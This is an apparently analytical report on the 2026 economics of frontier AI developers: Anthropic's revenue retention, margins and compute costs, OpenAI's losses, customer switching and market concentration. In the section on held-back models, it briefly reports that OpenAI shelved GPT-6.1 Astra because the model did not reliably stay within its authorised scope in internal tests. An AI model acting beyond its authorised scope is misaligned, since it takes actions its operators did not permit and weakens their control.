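The figure also doesn't measure a developer's share of its customers' AI spending, so it can be high even when they give most of their new work to rivals. Suppose a company spent $100 on AI last year, all of it with Anthropic, and now spends $2,000, of which $900 goes to Anthropic and $1,100 to its rivals. Its net revenue retention is 900%, although Anthropic's share of its spending has fallen from 100% to 45%.

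The way Anthropic charges explains much of the growth. Metered use brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so spending rises automatically when a customer gives the model more work and can fall just as quickly when the customer gives it less. A company that tried Claude on a few tasks in 2025 and used it to run coding agents across its engineering department a year later would have increased its spending many times over without signing anything.

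Existing customers also do not account for all of Anthropic's growth. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, based on figures from Sacra and Financial Express. Even if all of it came from customers included in the calculation, nine times that amount is $12.5 billion, or about 74% of the $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. At least a quarter of the 2026 figure therefore came from customers who had joined within the year or from Pro and Max subscribers. A developer that falls behind loses new customers first.

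A developer could suffer a large lag penalty and still have excellent net revenue retention. If a lag of several months had cut Anthropic's rate from 900% to 450%, the company would have lost half the revenue it could have earned from existing customers but still reported three times Snowflake's rate. The 900% figure also comes from a year when Anthropic was never far behind the best model, so it is weak evidence of how its customers would behave if it fell far behind.

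### Consumers

Individual users face the smallest financial cost of switching. Most can try another assistant on a free plan, and a paid subscriber can cancel at the end of the month. But they leave behind their past conversations and the facts the assistant remembers about them, and paying customers may also leave behind files and standing instructions kept in projects. As people start using assistants to schedule recurring tasks and work in their email or documents, they will have more to rebuild elsewhere. For someone who mostly asks questions, habit is probably a bigger obstacle to switching than any of this.

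Distribution and habit seem to be powerful, judging by the number of users. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users the same month, according to Sacra. Google can place Gemini in Search, Android and Chrome, where people find it without looking for an assistant. These totals don't show how many people use both, and someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts towards each.

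Claude's position shows that a strong model alone does not attract consumers. In June 2026, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's models were close to the best available at the time. Consumers may have stayed with ChatGPT out of habit, and many may also have found that older models answered their questions well enough. Either habit or satisfaction with older models would protect a consumer business that fell a few months behind.

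Anthropic's own figures give little evidence of whether consumers stay. According to Sacra, about 40 million customers each spent less than $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they brought in 26% of Anthropic's revenue. That averages about $230 each, close to the $240 a year that a Pro subscription costs when billed monthly, so most of them are probably individuals. The group also includes small businesses, and many customers joined partway through the year.

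Monthly subscriptions slow the loss of revenue when users leave, and metered pricing would end that protection. The analyst in Morningstar's interview expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions because its business has moved towards charging for use. For OpenAI and Google, whose consumer audiences are much larger than Anthropic's, habit matters more than the billing method, because most people who use a free assistant pay nothing.

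## Who earns a profit on frontier models?

Customers can switch model developers at short notice and prices fall every few months, so one might expect competition to eliminate profits. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, some investors doubted that the company could withstand rivals offering cheaper open-source tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

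Anthropic's accounts don't support that claim in its simple form. For every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, it spent about $15 on running Claude for paying customers, $19 on cloud partner fees and marketing, about $60 on research, and $10 on everything else. That totals $104, so the company made a small loss even though each sale brought in far more than it cost to serve. These shares come from figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and a calculation by OnlyCFO.

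### Anthropic's margins by period

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In November 2025 DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* put Anthropic's gross margin for 2024 at −94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every $1 they paid. The article gave projections of 50% for 2025 and 77% for 2028. Calculated from the prospectus, the margin was 12% in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic passed the 2028 projection about two years early.

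Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Its total compute spending, including research, grew from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. Within 2026, compute fell from about 72% of revenue in the first quarter to 48% in the second.

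Operating profit also subtracts research, sales and administrative costs. The table shows operating profit by quarter. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −35% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$974 million | +8% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | −3% |

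In the passage Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations.

Either cost is large enough to explain the loss. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic does not say how much extra it paid for short-term compute, but a premium of only 13% over the long-term price would account for the whole $567 million loss. If the premium was 50%, long contracts would have cut the cost of the same compute to $3.3 billion and left Anthropic with a profit of $1.1 billion for the quarter. Digitec guesses in *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* that temporary discounts on capacity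 rented from SpaceX had expired.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charge. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Adjusted profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Nolan attributes the lower margin largely to short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts probably lowered it too. If Anthropic had sold the same amount without them, the extra $600 million would have lifted the margin to about 18%. But it would probably have sold less at the old prices, so their effect on the margin was smaller.

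Anthropic's net losses are much larger but are a poor measure of its business. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Investors held notes they could convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, Anthropic had to record the notes' increase in value as a loss, although it paid out no money. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash and it spent $482 million on equipment, leaving $3.4 billion, according to OnlyCFO. It also paid employees $2.2 billion in shares. Had it paid them in cash instead, about $1.2 billion would have remained.

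### Why gross margin flatters a model developer

A typical software company also leaves development out of its cost of sales. But it can sell a product for years after building it, so the development cost is spread over years of sales. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than about six months old. If it stopped developing new ones, it would lose much of that revenue within a year, so at least part of its research spending is a cost of keeping its current sales.

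The split between serving and research costs is also partly Anthropic's choice. Anthropic runs all its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost, according to Tom's Hardware. Counting $1 billion of research costs as serving costs instead would cut the gross margin for the first half of 2026 by 6 percentage points without changing the operating result. Tom's Hardware also estimates that free use of Claude cost at most $640 million in that period, which is not included in the cost of serving paying customers. Counting all of it as a serving cost would lower the gross margin to about 81%.

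Sales through cloud companies make the margin look even better. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay as revenue and the cloud companies' fees as a sales expense, so the fees don't reduce gross margin. Subtracting partner fees and marketing as well as serving costs lowers the margin from 85% to 66%.

Outsiders may also have expected much lower margins because they counted different expenses as costs of sales. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44%. Subtracting all of that quarter's compute costs, including those for research, leaves 52% of revenue. PitchBook probably counted much of the research compute as a cost of serving customers. If so, its estimate was too low for gross margin but fairly close to the share of revenue left after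 all compute costs.

### Counting research as a cost of sales

OnlyCFO tried counting half of research spending as a cost of sales, which lowers the first-half gross margin from 85% to 55.5%. This implies that research cost about $9.7 billion, or 60% of revenue. For any other share *s* of research, the adjusted margin is

adjusted gross margin = 85% − *s* × 60%

| Share of research counted | Adjusted gross margin | After partner fees and marketing |
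|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 66% |
| A quarter | 70% | 51% |
| Half | 56% | 36% |
| Three-quarters | 41% | 21% |
| All | 26% | 6% |

OnlyCFO counts half of research spending and calls that share arbitrary. Research done in one half-year mostly produces models that go on sale in the next, so revenue from early 2026 should cover research from late 2025. Research spending grew about fivefold in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. If it grew steadily, it was about $4.4 billion in the second half of 2025. Charging that to the first half of 2026 gives a margin of 59%, the same as counting 45% of the research spending from those six months, which is close to OnlyCFO's 50%.

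This favourable result depends on growth. Anthropic's sales in early 2026 were paying for research from when it was much smaller. If research spending stopped growing, each half-year's sales would have to cover a full half-year's research, and the margin would be 26% at early 2026 revenue and costs. A developer is worse off if its revenue stops growing while its rivals keep spending more on training, because it has to match their research budgets out of flat sales.

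Counting all research probably overcorrects, because some of it produces methods that remain useful for several generations of models, and the research budget also covers Claude's use inside the company. Counting between a third and two-thirds of research spending seems reasonable, which puts the adjusted gross margin between about 45% and 65%. That is well below 85%, but competition has not eliminated it.

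OnlyCFO adds that the adjustment might matter less if AI models take over much of the research and make new models cheaper to build. That would help a developer's margins only if its rivals didn't spend their own savings on better models, and in a race for quality they probably would.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has published no accounts. The best figures come from its audited 2025 statement, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, or 1.6 times revenue. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and supplies much of its computing power.

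These figures don't show that OpenAI is now less profitable than Anthropic. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2025 was $2.14 billion, or 1.8 times its revenue, based on figures in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a summary on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. The two companies' finances looked similar in 2025, and only Anthropic has published later results. The reported figures also don't give OpenAI's gross margin, because the $34 billion includes research as well as the cost of serving customers.

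OpenAI's loss shows that having the best model does not by itself produce a profit. The company led Epoch AI's index for most of the second half of 2025, but it served hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing, while Anthropic sold mainly to businesses that paid for what they used. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit Anthropic's profits to this business model and describe OpenAI as unfocused and "money-burning". They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its financial estimates to investors. In July they forecast a third-quarter profit above $1 billion for Anthropic. The reported operating result fell short of that, but would have exceeded it without the donation charge.

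### Do margins shrink with distance from the frontier?

Anthropic kept its 85% gross margin while its best model trailed OpenAI's by up to about three months on Epoch AI's scores. A short lag does not necessarily destroy margins, at least when customers think the trailing model is better at the work they pay for, as many thought Claude was at programming.

Prices and running costs can be used to estimate what happens to a developer that falls further behind. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's cost structure stops releasing better models and keeps all its customers by matching the market price of the same capability. If that price falls 47% a quarter, as Roodman estimates, every $100 the developer used to earn shrinks to the revenue shown below. The developer used to spend $15 of each $100 on serving customers. In the third column that cost stays fixed, and in the last two it falls threefold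 a year, the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

| Months without a better model | Revenue | Gross margin, fixed running costs | Gross margin, falling running costs | Left for research and other costs, falling running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 85% | 85% | $85 |
| 3 | $53 | 72% | 79% | $42 |
| 6 | $28 | 48% | 70% | $20 |
| 12 | $8 | −85% | 38% | $3 |

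After six months, the developer could still report a gross margin of 70% but have only $20 left to pay for research that costs $60. Gross margin is therefore a poor warning of trouble for a developer that falls behind, because revenue shrinks long before serving each customer becomes unprofitable.

At the slower price decline that Zhu measured across the market, the developer would still earn $77 after six months, and about $69 would remain after serving costs, enough to cover all its research. The rate for real customers probably falls between this one and the faster one, so a developer six months behind would probably struggle to fund research at the leader's level but would not lose money on each sale.

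A company that has always followed the leaders is in a better position than a former leader, because it needs less research to keep its position. DeepSeek's V4 Pro seems to have taken about a seventh of the computation of GPT-5, on Epoch AI's rough estimate. If a follower's whole research bill were a seventh as large, and its sales volume the same, it would need about $9 instead of $60, and the $20 would cover it. But followers sell much less than the leaders, so each sale has to cover more of the research bill.

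Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax are Chinese developers of this kind. Both listed their shares in 2026, as Brookhart and colleagues note, so their published results could be used to check the calculation, which rests only on Anthropic's costs and on market prices. The French developer Mistral would be another useful test. It competes with the same American companies, but it may also win customers who want a European supplier, and their loyalty would raise its margins regardless of how far behind the frontier it is.

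Firms that only host open-weight models do not pay for training, so their gross margins are not comparable with a developer's. A host that keeps 26% of its revenue after running costs matches the share Anthropic kept in early 2026 after running costs and all its research. Competition among hosts of the same model should push hosts' margins down.

Hosts' prices also leave little room for profit. At the 90% discount that Demirer and colleagues found, a host takes in $10 for work that earns a closed developer $100. If the closed developer has Anthropic's costs, it spends $15 serving that work, so the host must spend less than two-thirds as much to make a profit. Smaller models and cheaper hardware make this possible. But the comparison suggests that when customers move to open-weight models, the market loses most of the profit from their work as well as most of the revenue.

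### Pricing power or a shortage of computing power?

High margins can mean that customers think Claude is worth paying extra for. Brookhart and colleagues list pricing power among Anthropic's strengths and expect the company to invest its profits in extending its lead. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* also presents the margin as an answer to doubters.

The same margins could come from a temporary shortage of chips. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware. In Kreps and Scheinkman's theory, scarce capacity keeps prices well above running cost even when products are interchangeable. Such margins would shrink once enough data centers opened, whether or not customers still preferred Claude.

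The shortage also made existing capacity more profitable. Anthropic had bought most of its compute 12 to 18 months earlier, before it knew how popular Claude would become, and the cost did not change with demand in a given quarter. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue grew by $6.8 billion while spending on compute grew by about $2.2 billion. The company warns that margins can also shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

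The list price of Anthropic's top model fell by at least a third between the two half-years, so higher prices did not cause the rise from 12% to 85%. Running costs per dollar of sales must have fallen much faster than prices. At most, pricing power explains why Anthropic kept so much of the saving instead of passing all of it on to customers.

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by a fifth in September 2026. A seller with more customers than it can serve has little reason to charge less, so the cut suggests that competition had begun to limit Anthropic's prices before the shortage ended. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost of a task by about 40% through a lower price and greater efficiency, and that it had preserved its margins. More efficient models also free up capacity, which eases the shortage. Falling costs had so far protected Anthropic's margins.

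Data center owners also benefit from a compute shortage. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost more per unit because other companies wanted the same chips, so data center owners captured part of what customers paid. Long contracts can reverse this. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity. Its costs could then fall while its rivals gain the capacity to compete harder on price.

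Demand could also weaken first. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) asks whether the market for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive compute in the third quarter, which suggests it did not lack customers, unless most of that compute was for research. Anthropic does not disclose whether it was. A compute shortage could itself have slowed growth by limiting how much Anthropic could sell.

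How far a developer can cut prices without a loss depends on which costs its sales have to cover. At its sales volume in early 2026, Anthropic could have cut all its prices by 85% and still covered the cost of serving customers. It could have cut them by only 26% if sales also had to cover research, and not at all if they had to cover its other costs too. OpenAI cut the input price of its Sol models by 60% in three months that summer, so price cuts of that size do happen in this market.

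The shortage probably explains more of Anthropic's high margin than pricing power does, because the company's margin changed far more in a year than its ability to charge a premium did. If so, 2026 margins overstate what a developer could keep after falling behind in a market with spare capacity.

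## What happened to the revenue of developers that fell behind?

Several AI developers have already fallen behind, and their sales give some idea of how much revenue a lag can cost. The best evidence would come from a natural experiment, where a developer falls behind for reasons unrelated to its sales. Few real cases qualify, and prices, products and customers' budgets were usually changing too, which could also have affected revenue.

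### How OpenAI lost ground with business customers

Ramp, the corporate-card company, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. In April 2026, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed.

OpenAI therefore kept its share of businesses but missed out on the growth. Its revenue still rose. The Information reported that it earned roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is 74% more than its average quarter in 2025. But Axios wrote that OpenAI had reportedly missed its internal revenue targets while Anthropic kept beating its own.

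Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, based on figures in Fortune (2026). A year later it was $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's was probably no more than about $7.5 billion. Willison quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% early in the third quarter to more than $40 billion, so at the end of June it was about $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total includes the cloud companies' fees, but Anthropic would still be ahead without them.

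OpenAI had the best model for nearly all of the year to June 2026 by Epoch AI's scores of general ability, but it was behind in coding agents, where Anthropic's Claude Code had become popular with businesses. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). A developer can lead on benchmarks and still lose revenue if it trails at the work customers spend most on. This case shows the size of a loss, but nobody has established how many months OpenAI was behind in coding agents.

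The biggest spenders moved to Anthropic first. Ramp's customers began spending more on Anthropic than on OpenAI around the end of 2025, about four months before Anthropic had more paying customers than OpenAI. Kharazian says 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two developers' revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp has about 70,000 customers, so the shift in spending may have depended on about 700 companies.

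Large firms were slower to switch. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed their technology chiefs about their plans for 2026. OpenAI received about 56% of the firms' spending on models, and 78% of the firms used its models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic. Anthropic and Google were taking share from OpenAI, but spending on all three rose strongly. If that survey and Ramp's data are both right, a developer that falls behind loses its place with start-ups months before it does with large firms.

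### The swing back to OpenAI

OpenAI regained some of its lost share in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter examined about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic and OpenAI tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. At the start of the year, Anthropic received three-quarters of what these companies spent on the two developers. By September the split was roughly even.

Anthropic may have sold these customers as much as before, or more. If their combined spending grew by half over those months, Anthropic's sales to them held steady and OpenAI's tripled. Spending probably grew by more than that, since it rose 74% on Vercel's gateway between May and July alone.

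Ramp's data show a smaller swing. In mid-September, Ramp customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time since December, but by the end of that week Anthropic was narrowly ahead again. In October, spending on OpenAI grew 2.1% and spending on Anthropic grew 0.5%.

Vercel's figures show hardly any loss for Anthropic up to August. The table sets the measures side by side, all for 2026.

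| Data from | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Anthropic's part of spending on the two developers | 75% (January) | about 50% (September) |
| Vercel | Anthropic's part of spending on the two developers | 83% (May) | 79% (June) |
| Vercel | Anthropic's share of spending on all developers | 65% (May) | 64% (August) |
| Ramp | Businesses paying Anthropic | 34.4% (April) | 44.8% (October) |
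| Ramp | Businesses paying OpenAI | 32.3% (April) | 40.6% (October) |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Vercel's monthly figures stop before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Astra took 7.7% of spending on Vercel's gateway in its first 12 days, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and from its third day it made up between 28% and 39% of spending on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's share of spending there was therefore somewhere between 20% and 28% in early September, up from 16% in June.

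The customers also differ. OpenRouter's sample is mainly start-ups built around AI, for which models are a large part of running costs. Vercel values all use at list prices, so it misses any discounts. And Anthropic could lose ground to OpenAI while keeping its share of the total, because Google was losing share at the same time.

Between April and October, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 10 percentage points and the share paying OpenAI rose 8, after a year in which OpenAI had gained almost nothing. OpenAI's gain came mostly from new customers.

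### What else changed that summer

Price is the most obvious rival explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and later price cuts gave customers cheap options that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's least expensive model on Vercel in July, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cost a sixth of that average. As Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) points out, Anthropic's customers had to leave to cut costs, whereas OpenAI's could switch to a cheaper OpenAI model.

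David Hsu, chief executive of the software company Retool, told reporters that his company now mostly uses OpenAI, mainly because of GPT-5.6. He estimated that Retool spends about 20% less than it would with Anthropic. Anthropic probably lost some of these customers because its range of products was narrow, regardless of how good its best model was.

Anthropic's own policies also mattered. When it released Fable 5 in June, it said it would keep users' data for 30 days for trust and safety purposes. Retool promises its customers that it deletes all data by default, so it never used the model. Other customers disliked the model's guardrails. Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data.

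Demand for Claude Code had caused frequent outages in the spring, which gave customers a reason to test alternatives. Some were also unhappy with Claude's quality, and Opus 4.7 tripled the cost of processing images. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software company Reevo, said he was moving spending to OpenAI partly to depend less on any one developer, a reason that would apply even if Claude were the better model.

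Business budgets were also under pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that the 1% of businesses that spend most cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, and that frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Anthropic earns most of its money from expensive models, so these changes would have hurt it more than OpenAI even if their ranking had stayed the same. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that AI use dips seasonally in the third quarter.

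Nearly all of these changes worked against Anthropic, so attributing the whole swing to a lag would overstate the lag's effect. Quality still seems to have played a part, because OpenAI began gaining before it cut prices. Its share of spending on Vercel rose from 13.3% in May to 16.1% in June, although its share of tokens fell, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Customers were paying it about 50% more per token relative to the rest of the market. GPT-5.6 did not go on general sale until July.

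The comparison is cleaner in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra, and both models had the same list price. In Astra's first 12 days, customers on Vercel spent twice as much on it as on Fable 5.1, and twice as many teams used it. Price cannot explain the difference, but data retention and the appeal of Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 might. Fable 5.1 still received about a third of spending on the two models, so buyers of the most expensive models did not all choose the same one.

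### Google, Meta and xAI had other income

Google's first model to lead many benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out two years after GPT-4. By late 2025, Google had briefly led Epoch AI's index and, according to the a16z survey, was gaining share of large firms' budgets.

A start-up two years behind might have run out of money, but Google had advertising revenue and its own chips, and its cloud business earns money even when customers choose Claude. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 2.1% on November 2, when Anthropic's amended prospectus showed the size of its computing commitments.

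Google's late start must have cost it chatbot and API revenue in 2023 and 2024, but the loss cannot be seen in Alphabet's accounts because advertising revenue is far larger. The case shows that a developer with other income can survive a long lag and catch up, but it cannot be used to estimate how much revenue a lag costs.

The evidence is clearer for a second slip, in 2026. Between February and mid-June, Google went from nearly level with the leader to four months behind. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 24% in June and 11% in July. The gateway's total volume grew 59% in July, so Google's volume there fell about 29% that month. Vercel describes Google's April share as a surge that later reversed, so measuring from April makes the decline look larger.

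Most of the token share Google lost went to DeepSeek rather than to the leader. DeepSeek's best model was about ten months behind in June. Many models are good enough for personal assistants, and Google ran 57% of the tokens for that work that month. In July its share fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled.

Google also lost spending, and almost none of it went to DeepSeek. The only open-weight developers to gain a notable share of spending that month were Moonshot and Z.ai, both about seven months behind in June. Google lost business to developers further behind than it was, so its lag behind the best model cannot explain the loss. Customers seem to have cared more about getting a cheaper model that was good enough for the work.

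Meta's case is less informative about revenue. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so it had few sales to lose when Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. It used advertising revenue to pay for a new laboratory, whose first model, Muse Spark, came out about four months behind the leaders. A company that relied on model sales could hardly have spent so much right after a failed release.

xAI, now part of SpaceX and known as SpaceXAI, gained business customers from a position well behind the leaders. In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Anthropic was at about 9% in April 2025, a year before it overtook OpenAI. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could follow the same path, with a coding tool first and a popular agent afterwards, and credits it with an "immense compute advantage".

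SpaceX can also sell some of that computing power, and Anthropic was among its customers in 2026. Income from rockets, satellites and renting out chips lets it wait longer for model revenue than a start-up could. It also gained existing users among programmers by buying the coding tool Cursor.

### When a model disappears from sale

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 comes closest to a natural experiment, because a US government export-control order caused it. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Within four days, customers on Vercel were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. The order took effect on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access until July 1.

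Reuters reported that Anthropic disabled the model for everyone, and Vercel, whose gateway carried the traffic, likewise describes it as offline for the rest of June. Tunguz (2026), in *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*, says it went offline only outside the United States.

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 65% in May, 61% in June and 65.1% in July. In July, Fable 5 alone accounted for 13.2% of all spending. Losing a model that would have taken 13% of spending seems to have lowered Anthropic's June share by only about 4 points, which suggests that most of that money went to its other models.

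The comparison is weak, though, because Anthropic also had 65% in May, before Fable 5 existed. Part of June's dip must therefore have another cause, such as OpenAI's gains. If the whole dip had other causes, the suspension cost Anthropic almost nothing on Vercel.

Once Fable 5 was back on sale, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, and Vercel concludes that the work returned but the customers were different. However, the share of new teams would have been the same if every June team had come back and nine times as many had tried the model for the first time. That could have happened because the model was on sale for only a few days in June but for all of July. Vercel does not report how many of the June teams returned, so its figures don't show whether a short absence drives customers away.

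Fable 5 then lost far more spending to Anthropic's next release than Anthropic had lost to the suspension. After Opus 5 came out in late July at half the price, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back on it. More of those teams moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel fell from 13.2% to 4.9% in August, while Anthropic's total share fell by only 1 point.

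Most customer spending was not on the top model. Fable 5 accounted for 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic two months after its release, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that loses only its best model can still sell the rest of its range, and has longer to recover than one whose whole range is out of date.

OpenAI's case is closer to holding back by choice. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Ramp's October figures show no obvious penalty. Spending on OpenAI grew faster than spending on Anthropic, although the share of businesses paying OpenAI stayed flat at 40.6% and Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points.

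This is weak evidence that holding back a model costs a developer little revenue. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, had just released GPT-6.1 Sol and by November had GPT-6.2 Astra, so it was never left selling only old models. Ramp's data also doesn't measure what the shelved model would have earned. If releasing it would have added 5% to October's spending on OpenAI, growth would have been about 7% instead of 2.1%, and nobody outside the company could tell.

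A longer delay would probably have been more visible. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, models on Vercel had a half-life of about six weeks and most traffic ran on models less than two months old. A developer with no next release would have nothing new to offer customers who switch that quickly.

The third kind of shock occurs when a supplier decides to stop selling. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12. OpenAI's models handled close to 5% of Cursor's traffic at the time, and Anthropic raised Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day, according to Tunguz. No figures for traffic after the cut-off have appeared.

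Cursor's exposure was small because its users can switch models inside the tool. By contrast, Salesforce made Claude the default model in Slack and its own AI agents that August, and customers who never choose a model do not react to monthly changes in the ranking.

### Developers' lags and revenues compared

The table compares each developer's lag with its revenue. The lags come from Epoch AI's scores in mid-June 2026. Few developers publish revenue from models alone, so the third column uses each developer's share of spending on Vercel, valued at list prices, as a common measure.

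| Developer | Lag (months) | Share of spending on Vercel | Other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 16% (June) | over $40 billion annualised revenue, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 65% (July) | $17.0 billion booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
| Google | 4.3 | at most 18% (June) | 11% of Vercel's tokens, July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 6.9 | 2.3% (July) | volume more than quadrupled in July 2026 |
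| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 6.9 | about 3% (July) | |
| DeepSeek | 10.3 | under 4% (July) | a quarter of Vercel's tokens, July 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | no comparable score | | 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it, October 2026 |

Google's upper limit is the four largest American developers' combined 95% share minus Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares. The figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek are estimates based on Vercel's totals for open-weight developers. Mistral and MiniMax have no row because Vercel gives no separate share of spending for either.

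Among the leaders, revenue does not follow the ranking by score. Anthropic was nearly two months behind OpenAI but received about four times as much of the spending on Vercel. Shares were much smaller further back, with developers seven to ten months behind each receiving between 2% and 4%. The table does not establish that falling seven months behind causes a developer to lose more than 90% of its revenue.

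That comparison between companies doesn't measure how much revenue one company loses by falling behind. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek never had Anthropic's revenue to lose. They also charge much less. An OpenRouter employee says Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, so customers who move work to them spend far less on it. DeepSeek's quarter of the tokens on Vercel is a better measure than spending of how much work it does, though much of that work is simple.

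Low revenue may also cause a developer to fall behind, because it cannot buy enough chips. American limits on chip exports hold back Chinese developers regardless of their revenue. Comparing developers at a single date cannot separate these effects from the effect of lag on revenue, and it overstates the revenue lost by falling behind if low revenue causes some of the lag.

Changes within one developer's sales are more informative, and they weaken the evidence for a link between lag and revenue. Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and have had more than 30% every week since February 8, 2026, reaching 46% at times. Their lag did not shrink to match. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it at about eight months in May 2026, close to Epoch AI's average since 2023. Low prices and the growth of routine work explain the gain better. The start-up Lindy moved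 all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions.

### Has the market become more concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal sellers score 2,000. Du estimates that the index for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 in early 2024, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over those three years, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

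Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. US competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated.

Du's shares probably reflect usage more than revenue, since the 13% for DeepSeek is far above its share of spending on Vercel. In July 2026, token usage on Vercel was spread across many developers, and its concentration index was between about 1,800 and 2,000, close to Du's estimate. The index for spending was above 4,200, because Anthropic's 65% share contributes that much by itself.

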